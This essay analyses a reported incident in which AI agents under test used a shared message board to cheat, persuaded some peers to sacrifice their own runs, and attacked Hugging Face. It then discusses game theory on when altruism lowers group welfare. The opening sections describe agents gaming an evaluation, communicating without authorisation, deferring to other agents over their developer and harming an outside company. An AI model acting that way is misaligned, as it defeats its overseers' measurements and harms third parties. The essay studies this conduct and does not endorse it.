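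Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board, mostly to find ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which gave the incident its name. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in public use.

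Much of the work on the board relied on what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, in which an agent would try something that might teach the others how to cheat but might also crash the agent or make it fail its own task. When agent 49903 proposed one, several agents near the end of their budgets quickly tried it. One of them reasoned that it would not be there to see the result, but that setting up the experiment would be altruistic.

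Later, the board's most active coordinator assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. A group trying to lose as little as possible from each sacrifice would do the same, since an agent that is about to run out of budget is less likely to solve its task anyway.

Some volunteers gained only a warning for the others. In one early case, agent 53927, which had little budget left, agreed to try something that might crash it for good. It announced the experiment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents had declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the attempt. On the evening of 9 July, an agent called off a different experiment because all its volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding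 16 hours, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

The agents sometimes openly discussed what they would give up. One agent running an experiment let a volunteer proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer, which thought its score was beyond saving, went ahead. Another agent, with a very large unspent budget, worried that stopping early would forfeit its chance of success. Others told it to sacrifice itself at once, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. The outcome of that experiment is unknown.

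KAM1196A was less willing. It had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, but tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A had no score left to lose, that the information would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The recruiter apparently wanted it to finish with a deliberately wrong answer. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. Its reasoning suggests that it did, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

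Agent 49903 eventually refused to take the risk that it had first suggested. Near the end of its own task, it prepared a more ambitious version of its experiment. It then estimated that the experiment had a more than 10 per cent chance, perhaps more than 20, of making the agent fail, and that success would matter in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. It cancelled the experiment minutes before handing in its work. No other agent seems to have punished it for this.

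These cases don't show how common such sacrifices were, because Wijk and colleagues give no total for self-risking experiments. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They report that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the volunteers look nobler than they were. In addition, most agents on the board had come across it because they were stuck, and agents with solvable tasks might have been much less willing to risk them.

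### A score that seemed worthless

KAM1196A's recruiter said it had no score left to lose. It was relying on a belief, widespread on the board, that a checker would read the record of the agents' work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. The agents had inferred this from a paper about ExploitGym. Many had already seen their answers in ways the rules did not allow, so they called themselves "poisoned" and assumed they could no longer pass.

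According to Wijk and colleagues, this belief was wrong. As far as they could tell, OpenAI used no such checker, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the answer it had seen. Some of the volunteers therefore gave up a score they could easily have had.

The mistake makes these sacrifices much easier to explain. Suppose an agent thinks its result has only a 1 per cent chance of counting. It then expects to lose 0.01 instead of 1. In the team of five with a benefit of 2, the threshold for t falls from 0.83 to about 0.02. An agent that cares only slightly about the others would volunteer, so volunteering is weak evidence that an agent cares a great deal about them.

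It is debatable whether giving up something that seems worthless counts as sacrifice. A patient who expects to die within weeks and volunteers for a dangerous drug trial gives up little, but still something, and if the diagnosis was wrong, the trial may shorten the patient's life by years. Similarly, a poisoned volunteer believed it was making a small sacrifice but actually made a large one. Some of the agents were also unsure. KAM1196A was reluctant to lose its budget, and the agent that thought it had almost no prospects had first worried about forfeiting its chance.

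The agents valued scores that might still count, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own answers. When an agent that had not yet seen its answer asked about using a new and barely tested technique, the agent that had developed it advised against it, because a score that could still count was worth more. Agents on the board thus tended to spare those that seemed to have the most to lose. This resembles triage, but the experiments could not prevent a larger loss if the checker they were meant to defeat did not exist.

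The mistake also affects who can be said to have decided. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes these events under the heading "They sacrificed their own", which suggests that the group chose victims. In the published cases, the volunteers made the final decision, so self-sacrifice is the better description, but their consent was often poorly informed. KAM1196A agreed under pressure, after a recruiter told it that it would lose nothing. The recruiter was acting for a project that others hoped to profit from, and it probably believed what it said. If it had known the claim was false, this would have been a sacrifice imposed by deceit.

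### Whose failure was it?

The poisoned volunteers' sacrifices were a collective failure if success is measured by how many agents pass the test. An agent that knew its answer could have submitted it and passed without making anyone else fail. Instead, some agents ended their runs to help solve a problem that did not exist. The most useful discovery would have been that improperly obtained answers still passed, but no volunteer is known to have reported this to the group.

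OpenAI, the agents' principal, instead wanted to know what a model could do by the permitted method, so agents should have failed impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. When an agent gave up its score on such a task, OpenAI usually lost no useful measurement. It would have lost more if the sacrifices had worked, because hundreds of agents would then have passed without showing the ability the test was supposed to measure.

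A sacrifice that helped the agents would therefore have harmed the organisation they were working for. The agents' scores and computing budgets served OpenAI's purposes, so they weren't really the agents' to give away. The same cooperation also caused losses for Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. So an agent's generosity towards its peers is not evidence that it will treat outsiders well.

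### What OpenAI says about the cause

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. OpenAI partly answers it in its own report. The company trains its leading models to work together using a collaboration tool, which lets a model launch subagents and divide a task among them. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool left notes for one another in services they shared.

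OpenAI believes that this unauthorised communication began "due to generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool". On this account, the models had learned that working with other agents was beneficial, and did so even where nobody had provided for it or permitted it. Training then rewarded some of these attempts. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious forms, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

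OpenAI had access to the training records, so its account is credible evidence about why the agents used the message board. But it is still the company's interpretation, and it covers only communication. An agent can be eager to exchange information without being willing to give up its own result. OpenAI has not published an explanation of why an agent would give up its own result.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, reports OpenAI's view that training models to serve as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Anderson asks how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one that a group assigns it. He considers this behaviour less worrying if subagent training largely explains it than if agents learned it as a general strategy for getting results. He also notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission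 in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, so improvised cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's models.

### Four explanations

Writers on the incident have proposed several causes. One is that OpenAI trained the agents on a team reward. Others are that the agents learned obedience, calculation or a general inclination to help. Training on a team reward could have taught them any of these, so evidence for one of them does not rule out team reward.

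A **team reward** would most directly explain why agents gave up their own scores, because above the threshold doing so would increase their reward. OpenAI knew the method well, having used it in OpenAI Five. Wijk and colleagues also found little free-riding. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but they did not try to leave the shared work to others, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. A team reward would encourage this behaviour.

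But there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained the research model this way. The company removed some details of the model's training from Wijk and colleagues' report. The use of subagents does not show that it did, either. A subagent that only reports to the model in charge has no separate score, so it cannot learn to weigh its own score against the group's. Team reward could explain the sacrifices directly only if OpenAI scored agents separately in training and then shared the rewards among them, which is conjecture.

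A simpler possibility is that subagents learned to obey. If training rewards a subagent when the whole project succeeds, it does well to follow the messages it receives, even if one tells it to drop its current work and it doesn't understand why. On the message board, it might then treat another agent's request as an instruction, although that agent has no authority over it.

Some of the evidence fits well with the idea that agents give themselves up for the group. KAM1196A reasoned at first that it should "obey collective". The volunteer facing permadeath gave weight to having explicit permission to proceed. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the board's main coordinator. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might have led them to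 accept such assignments.

Yet obedience does not explain the agents that tried 49903's experiment before the recruiters started, because they had read only a suggestion. KAM1196A also tried to delay after it had promised, and needed arguments as well as a command. An agent that simply followed instructions would have had no reason to ask what its own score was worth.

**Calculation of the group's benefit.** In their written reasoning, the agents often weighed the group's benefit against their own loss. KAM1196A reasoned that the experiment would be valuable to many and its own prospects were poor, so its sacrifice would bring a net benefit. The choice of volunteers with small budgets or apparently worthless scores also fits a group trying to gain the most while losing the least.

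Agent 49903's withdrawal shows that it could weigh a risk and refuse, but not that it was considering the group's interests. It put numbers on the risk before it withdrew. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, it compares the risk of failing with the few cases in which the new approach would be needed at all, and does not mention what the other agents would gain. An agent that cared only about its own score could have reasoned the same way.

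An agent's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what caused its choice. An agent that had already decided to comply might write a calculation that supported its decision. KAM1196A mentioned fairness and consistency as well as the total benefit, and its words don't show which was decisive.

**A general inclination to help.** Many agents helped others when it took little effort and brought them no benefit. They answered questions, offered to check one another's work and shared their discoveries. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. In their reasoning, agents often described the others as peers and said they wanted to help them.

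Such an inclination could come from sources other than team reward. Language models learn from human writing, which often praises generosity, and developers then train them to be helpful. Older models behaved similarly in the starvation experiments, where Claude 3.5 Haiku agents usually shared their energy with a starving neighbour. But an agent that does small favours may not be willing to give up everything, so helpfulness best explains the volunteers if they thought they had almost nothing to lose.

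Evidence also suggests that agents seldom joined the group's other projects mainly to help. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The classifiers found an interest in how the test was scored in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. An agent interested in the scoring could have wanted the information for itself, for others or for both. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the figures concern the attack, not the self-risking experiments.

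*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a less flattering interpretation. It describes agents that cared only about satisfying whatever graded them and pressured their peers to sacrifice themselves for that purpose. This fits the recruiters better than the volunteers. An agent that wants only a high score has good reason to persuade others to take risks, but no reason to take them itself unless it considers its own score lost. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on the mistaken belief about the checker. It also doesn't explain why an agent with no hope of passing would spend its last efforts on the others instead of stopping.

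The agents in Anthropic's experiments sabotaged one another while OpenAI's cooperated, but this does not show that OpenAI had trained for cooperation in a way that Anthropic had not. Anthropic had given its agents conflicting goals, whereas on the message board one agent's success did not prevent another's. Agents with the same training might therefore have behaved differently in the two situations.

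The most plausible account combines several of these causes. Training had probably made the agents ready to work with others, though it is unknown whether they were trained with a team reward. Many of them believed they would lose almost nothing by making a sacrifice, and some were under direct pressure to make one. Under those conditions, even a weak tendency to obey or to help could have been enough to make them give themselves up.

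An experiment could separate the explanations better than the transcripts do. It would give agents the same risky request, but vary whether their own score could still count, whether the message was an order or just information, and whether the result would help one other agent or a hundred. The results would support calculation if agents volunteered more often when a hundred would benefit, and obedience if only the order mattered. To test the effect of team reward, a developer would also have to train two models that differ only in that reward. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and even its own researchers cannot use it, so for now only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, is available for such a test.

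## When willingness to sacrifice makes the group worse off

Some of OpenAI's agents gave up a real score to help defeat a checker that apparently did not exist. They were wrong about the facts, but sacrifice can also leave a group worse off when no one is mistaken. Sometimes the giver loses more than the others gain. In other cases, every agent wants the best result for the group, but none can tell which of them should act. Most of these cases are failures by total welfare, and some are also Pareto-worse than what selfish agents would have achieved.

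### Gifts that cost more than they are worth

Suppose each of two agents can give the other something. Giving costs the giver 5 and brings the recipient 3.

| | Second agent gives | Second agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First agent gives | −2, −2 | −5, 3 |
| First agent keeps | 3, −5 | 0, 0 |

Two selfish agents keep what they have and get 0. An agent that considers only the other's gain will give, because giving raises the other's payoff by 3 whatever the other does. Two such agents both give, and each gets −2.

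Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls this the altruist's dilemma. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two middle outcomes, because both agents do better if neither cooperates than if both do. This happens when contributors give up more than the good they produce is worth. The taking game becomes the same game if g is larger than h, because an agent then gives up more by refraining than it spares the other. Heckathorn's example is his extended family, whose senior members decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another. They had each adult draw a name from a hat and buy a present only for that person.

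An agent that weighs both interests equally would refuse to give, since it would lose 5 and the other would gain only 3. Giving would make sense only if the agent counted the other's gain as more than 5/3 times as important as its own loss. Hamilton's rule also rules out this gift, even between identical twins, because relatedness never exceeds 1.

In other games, a much smaller excess of generosity is enough to make the group worse off. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, describes a game in which two players get $20 each if both look after themselves and $19 each if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets nothing and the other gets $40. Players who put a weight of 0.55 on the other's money and 0.45 on their own both give way, so each gets $19 instead of $20. With equal weights, neither would have a reason to give way to a player who was looking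 after himself, because the total is $40 either way.

Selfish agents can also fall into the altruist's dilemma if they can control one another, as Heckathorn argued when he first described the dilemma. If an agent can spend 1 to make refusal so unpleasant that the other prefers to give, this pressure brings the agent 3 and is worth applying. Both agents apply it, both give, and each ends at −3, though neither cares about the other. Colleagues who frown on anyone who won't contribute to a leaving present may be in this position, even if all of them would rather drop the custom. Group members can also use their influence to resist such demands, and in Heckathorn's account the result depends on which kind of influence prevails.

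### Paying to prevent nothing

Language models sometimes give even when giving is a waste. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six copies of one model play a game. Each agent starts with 40 units and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p.

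If each member contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing therefore benefits the group only if p is above one half. When p is 10 per cent, a group that meets the target gives up 20 units per member to avoid an average loss of 4 per member.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money could not benefit anybody. This may be partly because the instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split, but contributions stayed much the same when Huynh and colleagues removed the hints or used more neutral wording. Most of the models did contribute less at zero risk when told that only their own final payoff mattered.

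The models also contributed when success was impossible. In one version, a model played with five programs that never contributed, so the target was out of reach from the start. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently. Two of the models kept contributing in games whose outcome was already settled.

Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default and do not claim that the models were altruistic. The name is sensible, since the agent's behaviour and the group's loss would be the same whether the agent contributed its share out of habit or cared about the others but never checked whether its contribution helped. The five models were production models of the kind companies might use to run many agents at once, which makes the finding more relevant to real systems than a test of a single flagship model would be.

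### Two helpers with the same goal

An agent that gives equal weight to everyone's interests avoids the altruist's dilemma. Two such agents also can't face a prisoner's dilemma, because they rank all the outcomes in the same order. But they can still do worse than selfish agents. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2006) argues that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems where selfish agents have none. Tilley gives an example of such a game.

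His numbers fit two colleagues who each have a project to finish and one free afternoon. Each can spend the afternoon on their own project or the other's. A project is worth 9 to its owner after one afternoon's work and 10 after two.

| | Second works on his own | Second works on the first's |
|---|---|---|
| First works on his own | 9, 9 | 10, 0 |
| First works on the second's | 0, 10 | 9, 9 |

A selfish colleague works on his own project whatever the other does, because this gives him either 9 instead of 0 or 10 instead of 9. Two selfish colleagues therefore finish both projects, for a total of 18, the highest possible.

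Now suppose each agent cares equally about both projects. Both want to avoid working on the same project, because that would lower the total to 10. The first should work on his own project if the second does the same, and on the second's project if the second is working on his. The second faces the same choice, so neither can decide without knowing what the other will do. If each tosses a coin, they end up on the same project half the time and the total averages 14.

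The result depends on the premises that the colleagues choose simultaneously without being able to communicate, and that two arrangements are equally good. The colleagues had settled on one of them out of self-interest, and they lost that guide when they stopped preferring their own projects. They could coordinate again by adopting the convention that everyone works on his own project unless asked for help. Altruists who follow this convention do as well as selfish colleagues here, and they would also help when help was worth more.

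### Some altruism can be worse than none

The essay's other argument does not depend on a coordination problem. When agents care somewhat about others but more about themselves, total welfare may be lower than if they were entirely selfish. For example, suppose an aunt can promise to support her nephew, who can keep working or stop. The aunt's payoff is listed first.

| | Nephew works | Nephew stops |
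|---|---|---|
| Aunt promises support | 9, 13 | 2, 17 |
| Aunt does not | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |

If both are selfish, the aunt makes no promise, the nephew works, and the total payoff is 20. If each instead counts the other's payoff as half as important as their own, the aunt prefers to promise support whether her nephew works (15.5 against 15) or not (10.5 against 10). Once he has her promise, the nephew prefers to stop working (18 against 17.5), and the total falls to 19. If they cared about each other as much as about themselves, she would promise support, he would keep working, and the total would be 22.

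An intermediate level of concern for each other causes this result. The aunt is generous because she cares about her nephew, who cares too little about her to refrain from taking advantage of it. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma.

Concern for others can also weaken the threat of retaliation that can deter selfish agents when they meet repeatedly. *The Limits to Altruism* (Povey 2018), a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, uses a parable about an island where people, one at a time, finish a beer and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into somebody's garden. The islanders can deter throwing by letting the next person aim at the garden of whoever threw last. People who care more about others are less tempted to throw, but they are also less willing to punish, and a fine hurts them less if the money goes to someone they care about. In the version where every distance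 to the bin is equally likely, a clean island is easiest to sustain when people count another's loss as about 42 per cent as important as their own.

Povey also cites a 1988 theorem by Bernheim and Stark that outcomes in repeated games approach the best possible as altruism becomes perfect. So the danger is at intermediate levels of altruism, where most people are.

### Half a crowd of altruists

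A large population may contain both altruistic and selfish agents. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) asked when adding altruists to such a population can lower welfare, which they call altruistic perversity, in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*. Their model has so many agents that no single one makes a noticeable difference, and each either cooperates with or defects against the population at large. A selfish agent chooses whichever action gives it the higher payoff. An altruist cooperates if a slight increase in cooperation would raise average welfare, and defects if the increase would lower it.

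The main result is that perversity can occur only if welfare is a convex function of the share of agents that cooperate, meaning that each additional cooperator adds more to welfare than the previous one did, or takes less away. Welfare can then fall and later rise as more agents cooperate, so a population split between the two choices can do worse than one in which everyone makes the same choice.

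Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. If a share u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

18u² − 17u + 20.

| Share cooperating | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 |
| 25% | 16.9 |
| 47% | 16.0 |
| 60% | 16.3 |
| 80% | 17.9 |
| 100% | 21.0 |

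An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 19 so that the defector gains 2, which is far more wasteful than the gifts in the altruist's dilemma. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other gains 20. Sacrifice therefore lowers the group's total payoff when it is rare and raises it when it is common.

If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and welfare is 20. Hill and colleagues show that once altruists make up at least 17/36 of the population (about 47 per cent), there is an equilibrium in which exactly 17/36 of the population cooperates. Welfare is at its lowest there, about 20 per cent below the selfish outcome. Altruists accept this equilibrium because a little more or less cooperation at that point makes no difference to welfare.

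That equilibrium is unstable, since any small change would give all the altruists a reason to move the same way. Hill and colleagues measure perversity by the worst equilibrium and leave stability to later work, but their formula implies that the loss can be stable. Suppose 60 per cent of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate. If a few stopped, welfare would fall, so each has good reason to continue. The selfish 40 per cent never cooperate, and welfare stays at 16.3 when it could be 20 with no altruists. The altruists could escape this loss only by all stopping together, and the same is true for any share of altruists between about 47 and 94 per cent.

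The harm also depends on how the population behaves at first. If everybody is defecting, the altruists see that a few cooperators would lower welfare, so they defect too and cause no harm.

With other payoffs, altruists only help. In a second example, the welfare function curves downwards and peaks when 75 per cent cooperate. Altruists keep cooperating up to that point and then stop, which raises welfare from 2 to about 3.1 if there are enough of them. In the taking game, each further agent that refrains adds the same amount, h − g, so the graph is a straight line and altruists can't lower welfare there either. So whether a population is better off with more altruists depends on whether a sacrifice adds more welfare when made alone or alongside others.

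### Too few volunteers or too many

Some goods require only one person's sacrifice. If the power fails on a street, one resident has to spend time calling the electricity company, and everyone benefits. Diekmann (1985) modelled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n agents can give up c to provide something worth b to every member of the group, where b is larger than c. One volunteer is enough, and any others give up c for nothing. Neither choice is dominant, because an agent should volunteer if nobody else will and hold back if somebody else will.

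Agents that all act alike and can't communicate have to leave it to chance. Let q be the probability that an agent holds back. Volunteering yields b − c for certain. Holding back yields b unless the other n − 1 agents all hold back too, so on average it yields

b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).

In equilibrium the two must be equal, or every agent would choose the better one. This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that nobody volunteers is qⁿ, which is c/b raised to the power n/(n − 1). The table shows the results for b = 4 and c = 1.

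| Agents | Chance that each volunteers | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 37% | 46% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |

As the group grows, each agent relies more on the others, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 6 per cent towards 25 per cent. Having too many volunteers is the more common failure at every group size, but it does less harm, as each unnecessary volunteer wastes 1, whereas five agents without a volunteer lose 20 in total. Each agent gets 3 on average, the same as if it had been certain to volunteer. Diekmann remarks on how low the payoffs are. A group of five that appointed one volunteer would get 19 in total instead of 15.

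People do better than this in large groups. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that each person volunteers less often as the group grows, but typically do not find that the good is provided less often.

Caring about the group makes it less likely that nobody volunteers but more likely that too many do. If all five agents want the greatest total, each weighs its cost of 1 against a possible loss of 20 instead of 4, so qⁿ⁻¹ falls to 1/20. The chance that nobody volunteers drops to about 2 per cent, but an average of 2.6 agents volunteer, and two or more do 84 per cent of the time. The average total is 16.9, better than 15 but short of 19. *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, which applies the game to evolution, likewise finds that the problem persists among close relatives.

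*Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict* also suggests the odd remedy of making failure more damaging. If the damage to each agent doubles, the chance that none of five selfish agents volunteers falls from 18 to 7 per cent. No agent is worse off on average, because always volunteering still yields the same payoff. This is brinkmanship, though, because the group suffers twice the damage when nobody volunteers.

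When a shared benefit requires several contributors, having one too few can leave the group worse off than having none. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. With four agents, the total is 4 if nobody contributes and 3 if one does, because the lone contributor gives up its 1 without producing the benefit. The total is 10 if two contribute, 9 if three do and 8 if all four do.

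An agent that is unsure of the others may therefore be right to give more than its share, even though the extra is wasted if everyone is reliable. In the groups that Huynh and colleagues formed from two different models, one partner that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail when the other members had given exactly their share. Groups that had given extra could absorb the shortfall.

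### Are these only errors of calculation?

A defender of altruism can object that most of these agents miscalculated, and that an agent that wanted the best for the group would work out what its sacrifice achieves before making it. The objection holds for the altruist's dilemma, where anyone who compares 5 with 3 will keep the gift. It also holds for OpenAI's agents, which were mistaken about the checker. The aunt and nephew are better described as too selfish than as too generous, since they would have reached the best outcome by caring more.

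Mistakes by the agents do not explain the coordination cases. The two colleagues know every number in their table and have made no mistake. Neither knows what the other will choose, and they can't work it out by reasoning more carefully, because each is waiting to learn the other's choice. The five altruistic volunteers already follow the best rule available to agents that must all act alike, and they still waste effort most of the time. In the population that is 60 per cent altruists, each is right that its own cooperation helps, given what the rest are doing.

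Huynh and colleagues' results pose a different problem for the objection. When asked separately, several of the models they tested correctly identified whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would bring the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount in the game. Better arithmetic would not have helped these models, because they already had the right answer.

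Coordination failures among altruists are easy to repair once the agents can talk. If one colleague announces that he will work on his own project, the other knows what to do, and neither has any reason to lie because both want the same result. Selfish agents in a volunteer's dilemma have less reason to believe one another, since each wants the others to believe it won't act. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether language models keep to their publicly announced plans. In the volunteer's dilemma, nine models departed from their plans in 35 to 41 per cent of cases on average, and the rate was no lower in groups of ten than in groups of three. Some of these departures may have helped the group, as when an agent volunteers after saying it wouldn't. But a group that relies on one member's promise to volunteer could often end up with no volunteer.

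## Rules that decide who may be sacrificed

Once group members can talk, they can agree on which of them will give something up, but they still need a basis for choosing. The choice often follows from the group's objective, the quantity that the group or its designer tries to maximize. Suppose three agents can follow any of three plans.

| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
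| A | 12, 12, 1 | 25 | 144 | 1 |
| B | 10, 10, 4 | 24 | 400 | 4 |
| C | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 343 | 7 |

Adding up the agents' payoffs selects plan A, multiplying them selects plan B, and considering only the worst-off agent selects plan C. Under the sum, the third agent ends up with 1, although nobody voted against it or wished it harm, because helping it would take more from the others than it would gain. Raising its payoff from 1 to 4 would take 2 from each of the other two agents, so the total would fall by 1.

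Some agents lose under the other rules too. Moving from plan B to plan C takes 3 from each of the first two agents and gives the third only 3. If the first two were entitled to their 10, this is also a sacrifice.

None of the three rules determines which agent gets the low payoff, since payoffs of 12, 1 and 12 score the same as 12, 12 and 1. If the agents can swap roles and take turns getting the 1, each averages 8.33 per round, more than the 7 that plan C guarantees. This makes plan A much easier to defend. But an agent that gets the 1 because it is slow or lives furthest from the food will get it every round.

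### Arguments for the sum, the product and the minimum

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment to defend choosing the plan with the highest sum of payoffs. Someone must choose a plan without knowing which of the three agents they will be, and has an equal chance of being each. Their expected payoff is the average of the three agents' payoffs, which is 8.33 under plan A, 8 under plan B and 7 under plan C. Someone who wants the highest expected payoff therefore chooses A, which also has the highest sum because the number of agents is the same under every plan.

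A cautious chooser might prefer plan C to a one-in-three chance of getting 1. Harsanyi answered that the payoffs are supposed to reflect attitudes to risk already. Designers usually enter simpler quantities, such as numbers of apples or pallets, and his answer doesn't cover those. If the benefit of apples grows only with the square root of their number, the three plans have total benefits of 7.93, 8.32 and 7.94, and the plan with the largest sum is B.

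John Nash derived the product rule in 1950 by asking what agreement two bargainers should reach. He required that no alternative be better for both, that bargainers in identical positions get the same, that the result not depend on the scale in which each measures its own payoff, and that removing options that would not have been chosen change nothing. The only rule that meets all four conditions selects the option with the highest product of the bargainers' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The rule also extends to three agents.

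The condition about scales matters in practice. If we measure the third agent's payoffs in units a third as large, they become 3, 12 and 21. The sum now selects plan C, while the product still selects B. Anyone who uses the sum must therefore know how one agent's payoff compares with another's.

The product depends instead on each agent's fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. The table assumes that every fallback is 0. If the first two agents could get 9 each on their own and the third nothing, plan C would leave the first two worse off than no agreement. Plan A would bring gains of 3, 3 and 1, with a product of 9, and plan B gains of 1, 1 and 4, with a product of 4, so the rule would select plan A. Agents with better fallbacks get more, so each has a reason to improve its own fallback or damage another agent's.

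The minimum is associated with John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who knew neither their place in society nor the odds of any particular place would guard against ending up in the worst one. He was writing about a society's basic institutions and goods such as income and opportunity, so engineers use the term loosely when they call an objective "Rawlsian". *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the minimum as a special case of the generalised Gini function, which ranks agents from worst off to best off and adds up their payoffs with different weights. Plan B scores highest with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and plan C scores highest when all the weight is on the worst-off agent.

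Harsanyi objected that ranking outcomes by their minimum lets a tiny loss to the worst-off agent outweigh any gain to the rest. This rule ranks 7, 7 and 7 above 100, 100 and 6, and few people would accept it as a general policy.

Rawls's own objection to the sum was that it ignores the separateness of persons. Accepting a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache is sensible because the same person has the pain and the benefit. Using the sum extends this reasoning to a group as if the group were one person, but the agent that gets 1 doesn't enjoy the others' 12. A defender of the sum can fairly reply that almost every policy makes somebody worse off, and that a group that never weighed one member's loss against another's gain could hardly act. But this supports weighing losses against gains, not necessarily adding them up, since the product weighs them too.

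How strongly Rawls's objection applies to software agents depends on whom they work for. If three copies of a program clear one company's warehouse, the company may reasonably care only about the total. If each copy works for a different customer, one customer gets 1 so that the other two can have 12.

### Training agents with a fair objective

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a group has an unambiguous objective when all its agents have the same payoff, and that questions of value arise once payoffs differ. A designer can give agents with separate interests the same payoff by rewarding each one with the sum of their individual payoffs, but the training signal then no longer depends on how that sum is divided among them.

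In Cleanup, a standard test for learning agents, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. Agents are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning, so selfish agents eat and leave the cleaning to others until the apples stop growing. If the designer instead gives every agent the group's total reward, one agent may clean the whole time while the rest eat. The cleaner then gets the same training reward as the others but no apples.

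Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that maximising the total can marginalise some agents in this way. They replace each agent's expected payoff *x* in the sum with

x^(1−α)/(1−α), or ln x if α = 1.

At α = 0 this objective is the ordinary sum. At α = 1 it ranks plans as the product does, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. Of the three plans above, plan A scores highest when α is below about 0.18, plan B when α is between about 0.18 and 1.5, and plan C when α is higher. A small gain to an agent that has x counts in proportion to 1/x^α, so at α = 1 it counts twelve times as much for an agent that has 1 as for an agent that has 12.

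Xu and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup and in Common Harvest, where apples grow back faster if more are left nearby. They set α to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and compared the results with those from the same two training methods using the plain sum. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many has everything. The index is 0.29 for plan A and 0.17 for plan B.

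In Common Harvest, the fair objectives reduced inequality, and the agents ate slightly more apples in total. In Cleanup, inequality also fell, but the total hardly changed. An earlier method that also uses the α = 1 objective did about as well as the new ones in Common Harvest and seemed to do better in Cleanup.

If training works perfectly, no objective can produce a higher total than the sum, so the extra apples imply that the agents trained on the sum had not found the best plan. The gain may also be partly luck. Xu and colleagues report their results only as charts, and the bands around the curves show variation within a stretch of training, not between repeated runs. The fall in inequality is more convincing, because it appeared in both games and generally grew with α.

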